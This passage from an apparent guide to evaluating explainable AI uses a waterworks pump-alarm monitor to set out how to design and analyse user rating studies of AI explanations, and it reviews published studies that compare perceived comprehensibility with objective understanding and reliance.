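A random sample would consist mostly of correct alarms that the operators expected, and these probably get high ratings whatever the display shows. An explanation may add little to the ratings of correct decisions. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), participants rated how correct a system's readings of handwritten digits were. Correct readings averaged 4.73 with an explanation and 4.67 without, which was not a reliable difference. Wrong readings averaged 1.82 with an explanation and 1.62 without, so explanations made errors look slightly more correct. These were ratings of correctness, but a comprehensibility study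 that leaves out wrong decisions could miss a similar effect.

Suppose operators' ratings average 6 for expected alarms, whether correct or wrong, 4 for surprising correct alarms and 2 for surprising wrong ones. The ratings for a night with eleven expected alarms and one surprising correct alarm would average 5.8. With the same explanations, the ratings for the twelve alarms in the grid below would average 4.7.

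| | Correct: the fitter found a bearing fault | Wrong: the bearing was sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | 1. Pump 4, whining since midnight<br>2. Pump 2, vibration rising all week<br>3. Pump 9, bearing overdue for replacement<br>4. Pump 6, hot after a missed greasing | 5. Pump 5, noisy because of a loose guard<br>6. Pump 8, old bearing on a hot afternoon |
| **Surprising** | 7. Pump 7, bearing replaced last month<br>8. Pump 3, quiet and only slightly warm<br>9. Pump 10, a standby pump that seldom runs<br>10. Pump 1, every reading within its usual limits | 11. Pump 12, switched off since Tuesday<br>12. Pump 11, healthy pump with a loose sensor cable |

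The waterworks should report an average rating for each cell. A single average over the whole grid would not represent any real night, because the grid contains far more surprises and errors than usual.

Two experienced operators who won't take part in the study can sort archived alarms into the rows by looking at the readings and saying whether they would expect an alarm. What surprises one operator may not surprise another, so each participant should also state her expectation. Stumpf and colleagues propose a similar step for a study of intensive-care nurses, who would choose a patient to admit before seeing the AI's recommendation. The extra thought may affect the rating, but without this step the evaluator has to guess what each operator expected.

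The grid's columns are biased because they depend on fitters' reports, and operators send fitters to alarms they believe. The archive will therefore contain few confirmed outcomes for alarms that operators dismissed as absurd. The waterworks may need to inspect some dismissed alarms to fill the bottom row. The grid also leaves out faults that the monitor missed, since they produced no alarm to rate.

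Putting three alarms in each cell would make the grid more even, but half the alarms would be wrong. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, people trusted systems with error rates of 30% to 60% significantly less than one with an error rate of 3%. To avoid turning participants against the AI, Stumpf and colleagues suggest three errors in 20 cases for one study and 80% accuracy for another. The grid above still has four errors in 12 alarms, but adding eight routine, correct practice alarms brings the total to four in 20, or 80% correct.

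### What to compare the explanation with

An average rating of 5.4 for the bars means little by itself. Comparing it with the rating for the same alarm without an explanation shows whether the bars add anything to what operators already know. But people tend to welcome any explanation, so *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes studies that use uninformative or random explanations as the baseline instead. If the bars rate higher than an uninformative sentence, their advantage can't come merely from having something to read. The two explanations should be about equally long, since Wardatzky and colleagues found that longer explanations received higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46 with word count among the human raters).

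Ratings may fail to separate these conditions. In the experiment reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), informative explanations improved people's task scores, but the closing survey found no significant difference between informative, placebic and absent explanations. If the bars don't change the ratings, then, the bars may be unhelpful or the ratings may be too insensitive to detect a difference. Empty or random explanations should be used only in a simulator, because on a live shift they could lead an operator to mishandle a real fault.

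Comparing two explanation designs is the right approach when the waterworks has already decided to show an explanation and only needs to choose one. The comparison can't establish whether either design is better than no explanation.

Each operator can see one condition or several. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), participants see only one in slightly more than 55% of user studies, usually with at least 30 participants. Stumpf and colleagues also propose this, and it prevents *carry-over*, in which experience with one condition affects ratings of the next. With eight operators and two designs, though, only four would rate each design, and one operator who rates everything two points higher than her colleagues would raise her group's average by half a point. If every operator rates both designs, her higher ratings raise both averages equally.

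Carry-over from the first design can then affect ratings of the second. An operator who learns from the bars that the monitor relies heavily on temperature will find a later sentence about temperature easier to follow. *Counterbalancing* means that half the operators start with the bars and half with the sentence, so that neither design always benefits from coming second. It works poorly for a condition without explanations, because people can't forget what earlier explanations taught them. *CoAX* (2026) therefore never used that condition in a second session, and it showed only one type of explanation per session to limit confusion.

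Counterbalancing also can't remove the effect of what operators learned before the study. Those who have worked with the bars for a year will find them familiar in either session. The waterworks could recruit operators from a plant that has never used the monitor, or at least give its own operators practice with the sentence before they rate it.

The order of the alarms seems to be less of a problem. In two studies with 713 people, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) found that the order of an AI's outputs had only small effects on the quality of users' feedback. Random ordering is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort.

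### When to ask

The operator remembers a decision best immediately afterwards, but on a live shift she is also busiest then. If three alarms arrive together, a question on the screen distracts her from the pumps. The software can wait until she has dealt with the alarm and let her skip the question. She will then skip it most often on difficult nights, and the remaining ratings will make the alarms look clearer than they were. The waterworks should count the skipped questions and check which alarms they followed.

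Asking at the end of the shift avoids interruptions but relies on memory. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people's memory of how much effort a demanding task took depended separately on the most intense moment, the last moment and the average. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* found that people's overall feeling about a session with a word-learning app followed the average of the peak and the end more closely than the average over all pages. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, note that people seem to average an experience instead of adding it up. This suits the waterworks, which wants an average, but the extra weight on the worst and last moments could distort the result. If an operator would have rated six alarms 6, 6, 6, 2, 6 and 3, the average is 4.8,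 but a judgement based only on the worst and the last would be 2.5. These studies measured effort, discomfort and emotion, so the size of the effect on comprehensibility ratings is unknown.

In a simulator, the experimenter can pause after each alarm so that the operator can answer without neglecting the pumps. Every operator can also rate the same twelve alarms, which might take months to occur on live shifts. The alarm and its explanation should stay on the screen during the pause, or the rating will partly measure her memory. But pauses remove the time pressure of a real night shift, and an explanation she understands in the simulator may take too long to read at 02:40. The chosen design should therefore also be tested on live shifts.

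The operator should rate the explanation before she learns whether the alarm was right. Otherwise she may rate a clear explanation too low because the fitter found nothing, or a poor one too high because he found a cracked bearing. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, ratings followed performance, but everyone rated after seeing their errors, so the experiment supports this order only indirectly. On a live shift, the operator usually has to act before anyone knows the outcome, which is another reason to record her judgement then. A second rating after the fitter's report can show how much the outcome changes her judgement, but the waterworks should store it separately.

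Instructions also help raters judge an explanation separately from whether the prediction is correct. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) told raters to give higher ratings when an explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, even if the prediction was wrong. An operator who recognises a false alarm without help needs the same instruction.

### A protocol for the alarm study

The study compares the bars with a one-sentence explanation. Eight operators rate the twelve alarms in the grid on a simulator.

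1. Engineers check both designs against the model for all twelve alarms and correct any explanation that names the wrong reading.
2. The evaluator writes down the hypothesis, the question and the planned analysis, registers them publicly, and obtains ethics approval. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral recommend doing all of this before collecting data.
3. Eight working operators volunteer. The evaluator records their years in a control room and their training in AI and data analysis, and promises that supervisors will not see individual ratings.
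4. Each operator attends two sessions on different days, with one design per session. The evaluator tells her that the monitor is well tested but sometimes wrong, and explains how to read the display.
5. Each session begins with four routine, correct practice alarms, whose ratings the evaluator discards. Six alarms from the grid follow in random order. At three minutes per alarm, a session takes about half an hour.
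6. For each alarm, the operator first sees the readings and says whether she expects an alarm and would send a fitter. The alarm and explanation then appear, and she decides again.
7. The simulation pauses with the display still visible. She answers "How well do you understand why the system raised this alarm?" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), without learning the outcome.
8. She fills in a longer questionnaire at the end of each session. After the second, she also says which design she would rather work with, and only then does the evaluator reveal which alarms were false.

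The odd-numbered and even-numbered alarms in the grid form two matched sets, each with two alarms from each correct cell and one from each wrong cell.

| Operators | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Bars, odd-numbered alarms | Sentence, even-numbered alarms |
| 3 and 4 | Bars, even-numbered alarms | Sentence, odd-numbered alarms |
| 5 and 6 | Sentence, odd-numbered alarms | Bars, even-numbered alarms |
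| 7 and 8 | Sentence, even-numbered alarms | Bars, odd-numbered alarms |

No operator sees the same alarm twice. Each alarm receives four ratings with each design, for 96 ratings in total. If an operator drops out, her replacement follows the same row of the schedule from the beginning.

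## Analysing the ratings

The simulator study at the waterworks produces 96 ratings, twelve from each of eight operators. Ratings from the same operator resemble each other because some people rate everything high. Ratings of the same alarm also resemble each other because, for example, nearly everyone finds an alarm for a switched-off pump strange. A rating that partly repeats an earlier one adds less information than a new operator's rating of a new alarm. If an analyst averages the 48 ratings of the bars and the 48 of the sentence, then tests the difference as if all 96 ratings were independent, the analyst can badly misjudge the uncertainty.

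### A model with operators and alarms

A *mixed model* separates these influences. For operator i and alarm j, it is

rating = μ + β × design + operatorᵢ + alarmⱼ + (slopeᵢ + slopeⱼ) × design + residual

Design is ½ for the bars and −½ for the sentence, so β is the average difference between them in rating points. μ is the overall average, and the next two terms are how far ratings for this operator and this alarm usually lie above or below it. The slopes allow the difference between the bars and the sentence to vary by operator and by alarm. The residual is everything else, such as what the operator knows about that one pump.

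Suppose μ is 4.7 and the bars score 0.4 points higher than the sentence on average. An operator who rates 0.8 above average sees the bars for an alarm that usually scores 1.5 below average. Without the slopes and the residual, the expected rating is 4.7 + 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 4.2.

The analyst estimates β as a single number, called a *fixed effect*. She treats the operators and alarms as samples from larger groups and estimates how much they vary, which makes them *random effects*. For the alarm study she would add fixed effects for the session and the four kinds of alarm.

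Researchers often include a random effect for the people who gave the ratings but not for the items they rated. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) criticises analyses for seldom accounting for the sampling of stimuli. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a psychologist testing a new therapy, who should want conclusions that hold for other therapists as well as other patients. Wolsiefer warns that if the analysis ignores differences between stimuli, the results extend only to new participants who see exactly the same stimuli. The waterworks' twelve archived alarms will never recur, so its analysis needs the alarm terms.

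The full model is practical for ratings of AI output. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), people rated statements that language models had written to express a group's consensus. The analysis included general levels and slopes for participants and for the questions under debate.

### How many operators and how many alarms

The spread of each random effect shows how far the waterworks can rely on an average. The variances below are invented. Suppose the variance between alarms is 0.9 and the residual variance is 1.1. If the same n operators rate every alarm, the reliability of an alarm's average rating is

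reliability = 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.1/n)

The reliability of the average ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between alarms. Its formula is the same as that for Cronbach's alpha, with operators in place of items.

On live shifts, different operators rate different alarms, so a low rating may just mean that a strict operator was on duty. If, for illustration, operators' general rating levels have a variance of 0.6, the 1.1 in the formula becomes 1.7.

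| Operators per alarm | Same operators rate every alarm | Different operators for each alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

A live alarm usually gets one rating, from whoever is on duty. With these variances, about two-thirds of the variation in such ratings is unrelated to the alarms. Engineers shouldn't redesign a display because of a single 2, but they can act when several operators give low ratings to the same kind of alarm.

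Comparing two designs requires a different calculation. If every operator rates every alarm with both designs, the variance of the average difference is

variance = a/operators + b/alarms + 2 × residual/(operators × alarms)

Here a is the variance of the operators' slopes and b is the variance of the alarms' slopes. The general levels of operators and alarms cancel out because each contributes equally to both averages. The square root of the variance of the estimated difference is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the study's result and the true difference. The results below use invented values of a = 0.30 and b = 0.20, and the same residual of 1.1.

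| Study | Part from operators | Part from alarms | Part from residual | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 operators, 12 alarms | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.28 |
| 8 operators, 24 alarms | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.24 |
| 16 operators, 12 alarms | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| 8 operators, 12 alarms, each operator sees each alarm once | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.32 |

Doubling the number of operators helps more than doubling the number of alarms, although both produce the same number of ratings. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a note on whether to add people or trials to an experiment, also concludes that adding people gives the greatest statistical power. With eight operators, the standard error could not fall below 0.19 however many alarms they rated, because the part due to operators would remain. But if the designs' relative merits varied far more between alarms than between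 operators, adding alarms would help more.

The last row is the alarm study. Because no operator sees the same alarm twice, it collects half as many ratings as the full design, and its standard error is 0.32. If each design were given to a separate group of four operators, differences in the operators' general rating levels would no longer cancel out, and the standard error would be 0.63. Software that treated the 96 ratings as independent would report about 0.34 for the study with separate groups, roughly half the real uncertainty.

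### What follows for a handful of experts

At the usual 5% significance level, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times its standard error. For the alarm study, that is 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, or slightly more because eight operators are too few to estimate precisely how much ratings vary between operators. The study would probably detect a large improvement, but it would usually miss one of half a point. A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore poor evidence that the bars and the sentence are equally comprehensible.

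A plant that can't recruit more operators can narrow its claim. If the eight operators are its entire control-room staff, and it only wants to know which display suits them, they are the whole population. The standard error then no longer includes the part from sampling operators and falls to 0.25, but the result doesn't apply to anyone hired later.

Mixed models can also be too complex for data from only eight people. The software may fail to find a solution, or may estimate that operators' slopes don't vary at all, which is implausible. A simpler analysis is to average each operator's ratings for each design and subtract one average from the other. The eight differences fit on one line, so a reader can see whether seven operators rated the bars slightly higher or two rated them much higher. This method does not account for the choice of alarms, so the analyst should repeat the comparison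 for each alarm.

### Equally spaced numbers or ordered categories

A rating scale gives only the order of the ratings, but the calculations so far treat the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. An operator may move easily from 4 to 5 but reserve 7 for alarms that leave her with no questions.

An *ordinal model* uses only the order. It assumes that the operator has a continuous sense of how comprehensible the alarm is, and that her rating depends on which thresholds this sense has passed. In symbols,

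P(rating ≤ k) = F(τₖ − η)

Here τₖ is the threshold between ratings k and k + 1, and η is the sum of the same design, operator and alarm effects as before. F is the cumulative form of a bell-shaped distribution, usually the normal or the similar logistic. The analyst estimates the thresholds from the data, and they can be unevenly spaced.

In another invented example, surprising alarms with the sentence receive 5% threes, 15% fours, 30% fives, 30% sixes and 20% sevens. On a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the thresholds between these ratings are −1.64, −0.84, 0 and 0.84. If the bars raise operators' sense of comprehensibility by 0.5, the share of sevens rises from 20% to 37%, and the average rating from 5.45 to 5.95.

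Suppose expected alarms start 1.0 higher on the same curve. Their average rating with the sentence is 6.37, and the same gain of 0.5 raises it only to 6.67, because many operators have already pressed 7. An analyst comparing averages would find a benefit of 0.50 for surprising alarms and 0.30 for expected ones, and might conclude that the bars help most with surprises, although they help equally with both kinds of alarm in this example.

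*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), by Liddell and Kruschke, shows that treating ratings as equally spaced can produce false alarms and missed effects, and can even reverse which group has the higher average. Liddell and Kruschke surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article that mentioned "Likert" and analysed ordinal data had treated the data this way. They add that no analysis of the averages can reliably detect the problem, so an analyst has to fit an ordinal model as well to check for it.

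Researchers in human-computer interaction are more divided. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) examined 94 papers from CHI, the field's main conference. Of 527 classifiable tests on ordinal data, 319 assumed equal spacing, including 61 Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Researchers often choose this test in order to avoid assumptions about their data, but it subtracts ratings from each other before ranking the differences. Only ten analyses used the kind of ordinal model described here.

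It is less clear how often the choice changes a conclusion. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed some of the questionnaire ratings from a study of training in virtual reality. The original researchers had found no significant differences between four ways of learning in how useful people rated the training or how demanding they rated the task. Using ordinal models, Syiem and Velloso found two, in ratings of physical demand and stress (p = 0.019 and p = 0.037). But they compared three conditions with a fourth on nine scales, and 27 comparisons would produce one or two such results by chance. The difference in physical demand was not significant in a rank-based test, which doesn't assume equal spacing either. The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence that assuming equal spacing had hidden a real effect.

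*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of how deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rate captions, reports both kinds of model. It argues that the two should give similar results when ratings are not very skewed and few are at the ends of the scale.

An ordinal model is preferable for a single comprehensibility item, particularly when many operators choose 6 or 7, or when the question is whether an explanation helps one group more than another. It doesn't suit the average of a six-item questionnaire, because an average is not a category, and Syiem and Velloso note that it can work poorly for ratings on a slider from 0 to 100. In explainability research, *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) used an ordinal model with random effects to analyse ratings of highlighted text. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting such models in the free statistics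 program R.

The standard ordinal model assumes that a design shifts everyone's sense of comprehensibility by the same amount at every threshold, without making opinions more varied. Bars that pleased half the operators and confused the rest would violate this assumption. Extended versions relax it but require estimating more parameters, and a dozen operators may not provide enough data. The waterworks could report the difference in points, which managers can understand, and use an ordinal model to check that the conclusion holds.

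### Generated text beside a chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, applied many of these methods to a question close to the waterworks' own. They tested whether charts that explain an AI model seem more comprehensible when a language model adds a written description. The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received an image of each chart and some background on the AI model, then wrote a short text on the AI's purpose, how to read the chart, what it showed and why it mattered.

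The 128 participants, recruited online, saw seven scenarios, including a credit-risk model, a patient's risk of death and a possible defect on a circuit board. Each person went through all seven with the chart alone and all seven with the added text, and half of them began with the charts alone. After each page they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about trust in the prediction and one that read "I understand how the model works".

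| | Chart alone | Chart with text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

The preregistered model included a general level for each participant but no slopes, so it treated the text's benefit as the same for everyone. The standard error of the difference in understanding was 0.041 under this model. When Truss and colleagues let the benefit vary between people, the standard error rose to 0.066, and the 95% interval ran from 0.22 to 0.48. The effect remained clear but varied a great deal between participants. Understanding ratings rose with the text for 55.5% of participants, stayed the same for 18.8% and fell for 25.8%. The standard deviation of the individual benefits was 0.49, larger than the average benefit.

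On a seven-point scale, that figure corresponds to a variance of about 0.54 for the operators' slopes, compared with the 0.30 invented for the waterworks. With that variance, the standard error for eight operators and twelve alarms in the full design would be 0.33 instead of 0.28.

Truss and colleagues treated the seven scenarios as fixed, so strictly speaking the results apply only to new people looking at the same seven charts. The benefit was positive in every scenario, and the overall benefit stayed between 0.32 and 0.38 when any one scenario was left out. This consistency is reassuring, but seven charts are a small sample of those people see at work.

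An ordinal model supported the main result. The odds of a rating above any given point on the understanding scale were 1.89 times as high with the text as without it (95% interval 1.52 to 2.38). Truss and colleagues also report that the text helped most among people who seldom used explanation tools, and that ratings rose most in the two scenarios where they were initially lowest. They tested the first pattern only by treating the ratings as equally spaced. A ceiling effect could explain part of both patterns, since people who already answer 4 or 5 have little room to move up.

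A stricter test uses only each person's first seven ratings, given before they saw the other condition. In these ratings, the benefit for understanding was still 0.35, and the benefit for trust was 0.10, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.32. That interval includes the original trust estimate of 0.26, so the test does not rule out the original effect, but the evidence for it depends on people having seen both versions.

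#### Did understanding produce the trust?

Truss and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to examine whether the text increased trust by increasing perceived understanding. For each person, they calculated how much the average ratings of understanding and trust changed when the text was present. Understanding rose by 0.351 on average, and each additional point of understanding went with 0.682 additional points of trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.239 (95% interval 0.115 to 0.380), nearly all of the 0.255 total change in trust. The remaining effect, estimated at 0.016, could easily be zero.

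This pattern would also appear if trusting a prediction more led people to feel that they understood the model, or if a pleasant, fluent text raised both ratings among people who liked it. Participants gave the two ratings together on each page, and the experiment varied only the text, not understanding independently of it. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't establish a causal mechanism and that a logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding.

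#### What the participants were rating

Four of the seven charts explained a single decision, but the item was always about the model. The chart for the circuit board marked a suspicious area on one board, and the text beside it stated that the marking did not show why the anomaly had occurred. A reader learns little from either about how the model works, yet agreement with the item rose more in this scenario (0.53) than in any other. The study found no reliable difference between local and global explanations (p = 0.80). It can't show whether the text made individual decisions more comprehensible, because no item covered them.

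Many participants probably rated the text for the circuit board without finishing it. The text had about 200 words, but half the participants spent 14.8 seconds or less on that page, including the time to enter their ratings, and few people read that quickly. A comparison with a placebic text of the same length would have shown whether the content mattered.

Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all three attention checks. Among these 75, the benefit for understanding was 0.38, so careless answers probably didn't create it. The checks may have been faulty. Almost a third of the participants failed a question about whether 2010 came after 1990, and Truss and colleagues couldn't rule out an error in the answer key.

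Nobody tested the participants' objective understanding, by forward simulation or any other task, so the 0.35-point difference shows only that people felt they understood the model better.

### What to report

An average leaves out most of what the engineers need. For each design, the waterworks should also publish a table showing how many ratings fell on each point of the scale and how many questions were skipped. Readers can then see whether an average of 5 came from operators who mostly chose 5 or from a mixture of 3s and 7s.

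The engineers also need results for each alarm, since they repair displays one kind of alarm at a time. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* that such figures should come from an ordinal mixed model instead of raw averages. They discuss published ratings of words and pictures, but the same reasons apply to alarms. The model adjusts for how strict or generous each rater is, which matters when different operators rated different alarms. It also pulls extreme averages based on few ratings towards the overall average. With the invented variances and three operators, an alarm averaging 2.0 in a set averaging 4.7 would move to about 2.8.

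Disagreement between operators should have its own column. *SocioLex-CZ*, a collection of ratings for Czech words and images, reports the counts for each scale point and summarises disagreement as *entropy*. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and rises as answers spread over more categories. Two invented alarms illustrate a weakness of this measure.

| Alarm | Eight ratings | Average | Entropy | Standard deviation |
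|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Pump 11 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Entropy ignores the distance between categories, so it treats a mild difference of opinion like a complete split. The standard deviation separates the two alarms but assumes that the categories are equally spaced. Printing the count for each category avoids both problems. The engineers should ask the operators about pump 11 before changing anything, because half of them may know something about the pump that the display doesn't show.

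Every estimate should have an interval. If the bars score 0.6 points higher than the sentence in the alarm study, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.3. Reporting this as "no significant difference" would hide the possibility that the bars are more than a point better. Averages for single alarms are even less certain. With four ratings per design, they could be off by a point or more in either direction, so a ranking of the twelve alarms should include their intervals.

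## Checking ratings against understanding and reliance

To find out whether operators understood the alarms they rated, the evaluator has to give them tasks they can get wrong. Four kinds of task can accompany the rating.

| Test | Question for the operator | What a good score shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the model raise an alarm for these readings from pump 7? | She can anticipate the model | Whether the model's alarms are right |
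| Change question | Would the alarm for pump 4 clear if its vibration returned to normal? | She knows which readings this alarm depends on | What the model does with other pumps |
| Error detection | Is this alarm correct? | She can tell good alarms from bad ones | Whether the explanation helped, since she may know from the pump |
| Reliance | Would you send a fitter? (before and after the alarm) | The alarm changes her actions for the better | Why she changed her mind |

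In the simple alarm model from the discussion of faithfulness (2.0 × vibration + 0.5 × temperature − 1), temperature set off the alarm for pump 4, but the display named vibration as the cause. An operator who believed the display would probably say, wrongly, that the alarm would clear if vibration fell to 0. She would probably also expect no alarm for pump 7, with a vibration of 0.1 and a temperature of 2.0, although its score of 0.2 is above the threshold of 0. Her wrong answers would show that she had misunderstood the model, but the engineers would need the faithfulness check to tell whether she had misread the display or the display was wrong.

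A careless choice of cases makes forward simulation too easy. If the model raises no alarm for nine pumps in ten, an operator who always answers "no alarm" is right 90% of the time, so about half the test cases should produce an alarm. The test should also include cases the model gets wrong, because otherwise an operator who ignores the model and judges the pumps directly will seem to predict it well. The tester should hide the explanation for each new case, because a display headed "vibration well above normal" reveals the answer.

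Measuring error detection requires both the share of wrong alarms that the operator rejects and the share of correct alarms that she accepts. An operator who rejects every alarm catches all the wrong ones, while one who accepts every alarm still judges eight of the twelve alarms in the study grid correctly (67%).

Reliance differs from error detection because actions have costs. Suppose a fitter's visit costs €200 and prevents a bearing failure that would cost €20,000. Sending the fitter is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds 1%. An operator who thinks an alarm is probably false and still sends the fitter is not relying on it blindly. The evaluator should therefore tell the operator the costs in advance, and ask what she believes as well as what she would do.

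### Early evidence that ratings and tests diverge

Two studies from 2020 gave researchers reason to doubt that ratings could replace such tests. As Schuff and colleagues recount, Hase and Bansal asked participants whether an explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". The answers did not predict how well they could anticipate the system's outputs. Buçinca and colleagues found that people could prefer and trust one decision aid but perform better with another. Trust ratings in their study also did not predict how well participants anticipated what the system would do.

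Both results could mean that people judge their own understanding poorly, or that the researchers asked about something too different from what the test measured. A person can trust a system, or like its explanations, without claiming to know what it will do next. Schuff and colleagues therefore compared how well people predicted the system's behavior with how predictable they rated it, a rating much closer to the test.

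### Explanation format, noise and predictability

This was the purpose of the second study, in which 200 online workers examined the program that classifies restaurant reviews. The program looks up a positive or negative score for each word, adds the scores, and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. Explanations based on these word scores are faithful by design. The program handles negation badly. It calls "Not bad!" negative, and it treats "I do not like it!" as negative but "I don't like it!" as positive.

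Schuff and colleagues divided the participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups used the ordinary program. They saw no explanation, highlighted words, or bars showing each word's importance, and each of these three conditions came with or without a box for trying out their own sentences. The other two groups saw no explanations and used a version of the program that added a medium or high level of random noise to the word scores.

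All participants studied 20 example sentences, including two that appeared twice so that participants could see whether the program was consistent. They then predicted the program's output for 20 new sentences and completed the predictability scale and several other scales. The ordinary program got ten of the new sentences wrong, so a participant who went only by the meaning of the reviews would have predicted half its outputs correctly.

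| What varied | Perceived predictability | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation format | Changed (p = 0.03) | No reliable change (p = 0.24) |
| Noise | No reliable change (p = 0.67) | Changed (p < 0.01) |

Highlighting and bars communicate the same importance values. Among people who had not tried their own sentences, highlighting had an advantage of about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, based on the coefficients (p = 0.010). The advantage disappeared among people who had tried their own sentences. The study can't show whether highlighting made people overconfident or bars made them underrate what they knew.

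Judging by the coefficients, noise, by contrast, lowered correct predictions by roughly 15 percentage points. The medium and high levels did not reliably differ. Some loss was inevitable, since nobody can predict random changes, but participants rated the noisy program about as predictable as the ordinary one. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth accounts for these ratings, since participants had their own opinions of the reviews. Operators who know their pumps well could likewise keep giving high ratings to a pump monitor that became erratic after a software update.

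Only groups without explanations saw the noisy program, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have alerted participants to the noise. The statistical model also controlled for participants' scores on the SIPA scale, which measures something very similar to perceived predictability and correlated with it at 0.856. If noise lowered both scores, controlling for SIPA could have hidden much of the noise's effect on perceived predictability.

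#### A correlation of 0.05 and a significant association

Across all 200 participants, perceived predictability was practically unrelated to correct prediction (correlation 0.05, p = 0.478). But when the researchers adjusted for trust, completion time, noise and other factors, people who found the program more predictable predicted it moderately better (p = 0.01).

The difference probably has much to do with trust. People who found the program predictable also tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.558), and after adjustment, those who trusted it more made worse predictions. In the simple correlation, this can cancel out the association between higher predictability ratings and better predictions.

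A formula for two ratings shows how this works. Let P be perceived predictability, T trust and C correct predictions, all measured in standard deviations. The association between P and C among people with the same trust is

adjusted association = (r(P,C) − r(P,T) × r(T,C)) / (1 − r(P,T)²)

The study found a correlation of 0.05 between perceived predictability and correct predictions, and 0.558 between perceived predictability and trust. Suppose the correlation between trust and correct predictions was −0.20, an invented value. The standardized regression coefficient for perceived predictability, controlling for trust, would be (0.05 + 0.112) / (1 − 0.311) = 0.23. Among equally trusting people, those one standard deviation higher in perceived predictability would then score 0.23 standard deviations higher on the test, even though the simple correlation is almost zero.

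Schuff and colleagues point to the shape of the relationship. Their model can fit curves, whereas an ordinary correlation measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. Adjusting for noise probably helped too, because noise changed people's success without changing their ratings.

They also report that perceived predictability predicted correctness but not the reverse. This asymmetry shouldn't be read as evidence of cause and effect, because in a linear regression with the same variables, the test would give the same result in both directions. Their software shrank the influence of the SIPA scores to zero when predicting correctness, but kept the scores when predicting perceived predictability, where they left little for other variables to explain. The adjusted result is of little help to an engineer who has only the ratings, because the relationship between the ratings alone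 and understanding is 0.05.

### Easy explanations that people over-generalise

A user can also read an explanation correctly but draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants judged explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements. The researchers used models simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was faithful.

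Each participant saw four explanations: a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall, a plot of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements, a counterfactual sentence, and the model itself, shown as a decision tree or an equation. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other.

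For example, the bar chart shows whether glucose is the model's most important measurement. It doesn't show whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because importance doesn't indicate whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk. Someone who answers "true" is relying on general knowledge or a guess about how such charts work.

| Explanation | Correct on what it settled | Correct on what it left open |
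|---|---|---|
| Plot of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, so with three of the explanations participants did worse than chance at recognising what they couldn't infer. For the bar chart and the AI model itself, participants who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who answered "cannot infer".

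Participants rated the plot and the bar chart easiest to understand. These ratings were reasonable for what the explanations showed, since participants did best on statements they could check against the plot and the bar chart. However, the ratings did not predict the conclusions participants would draw beyond what the explanations showed.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the more comprehensible explanations were also the more misleading, which goes a little beyond their data. People found the model itself hard to understand, but they recognised its limits no more reliably than those of the plot or the bar chart. Only the counterfactual clearly differed from the others. The study tested four explanations and used different statements for each, so it gives good evidence that easy explanations can mislead, but weaker evidence that they mislead because they are easy.

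The waterworks can fix this by offering "can't tell from this display" as an answer to its change questions. The bars beside the pump 4 alarm show how strongly each reading counted, but not how far vibration would have to fall before the alarm cleared, so any figure an operator gives is made up.

### Telling users what an explanation cannot show

Developers might state the limits of an explanation if people don't notice them. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation left out something the interviewees wanted to know, they usually made an assumption about it. All nine saw curves of how the score would change with each fact about the applicant, and they took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of how important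 that fact had been.

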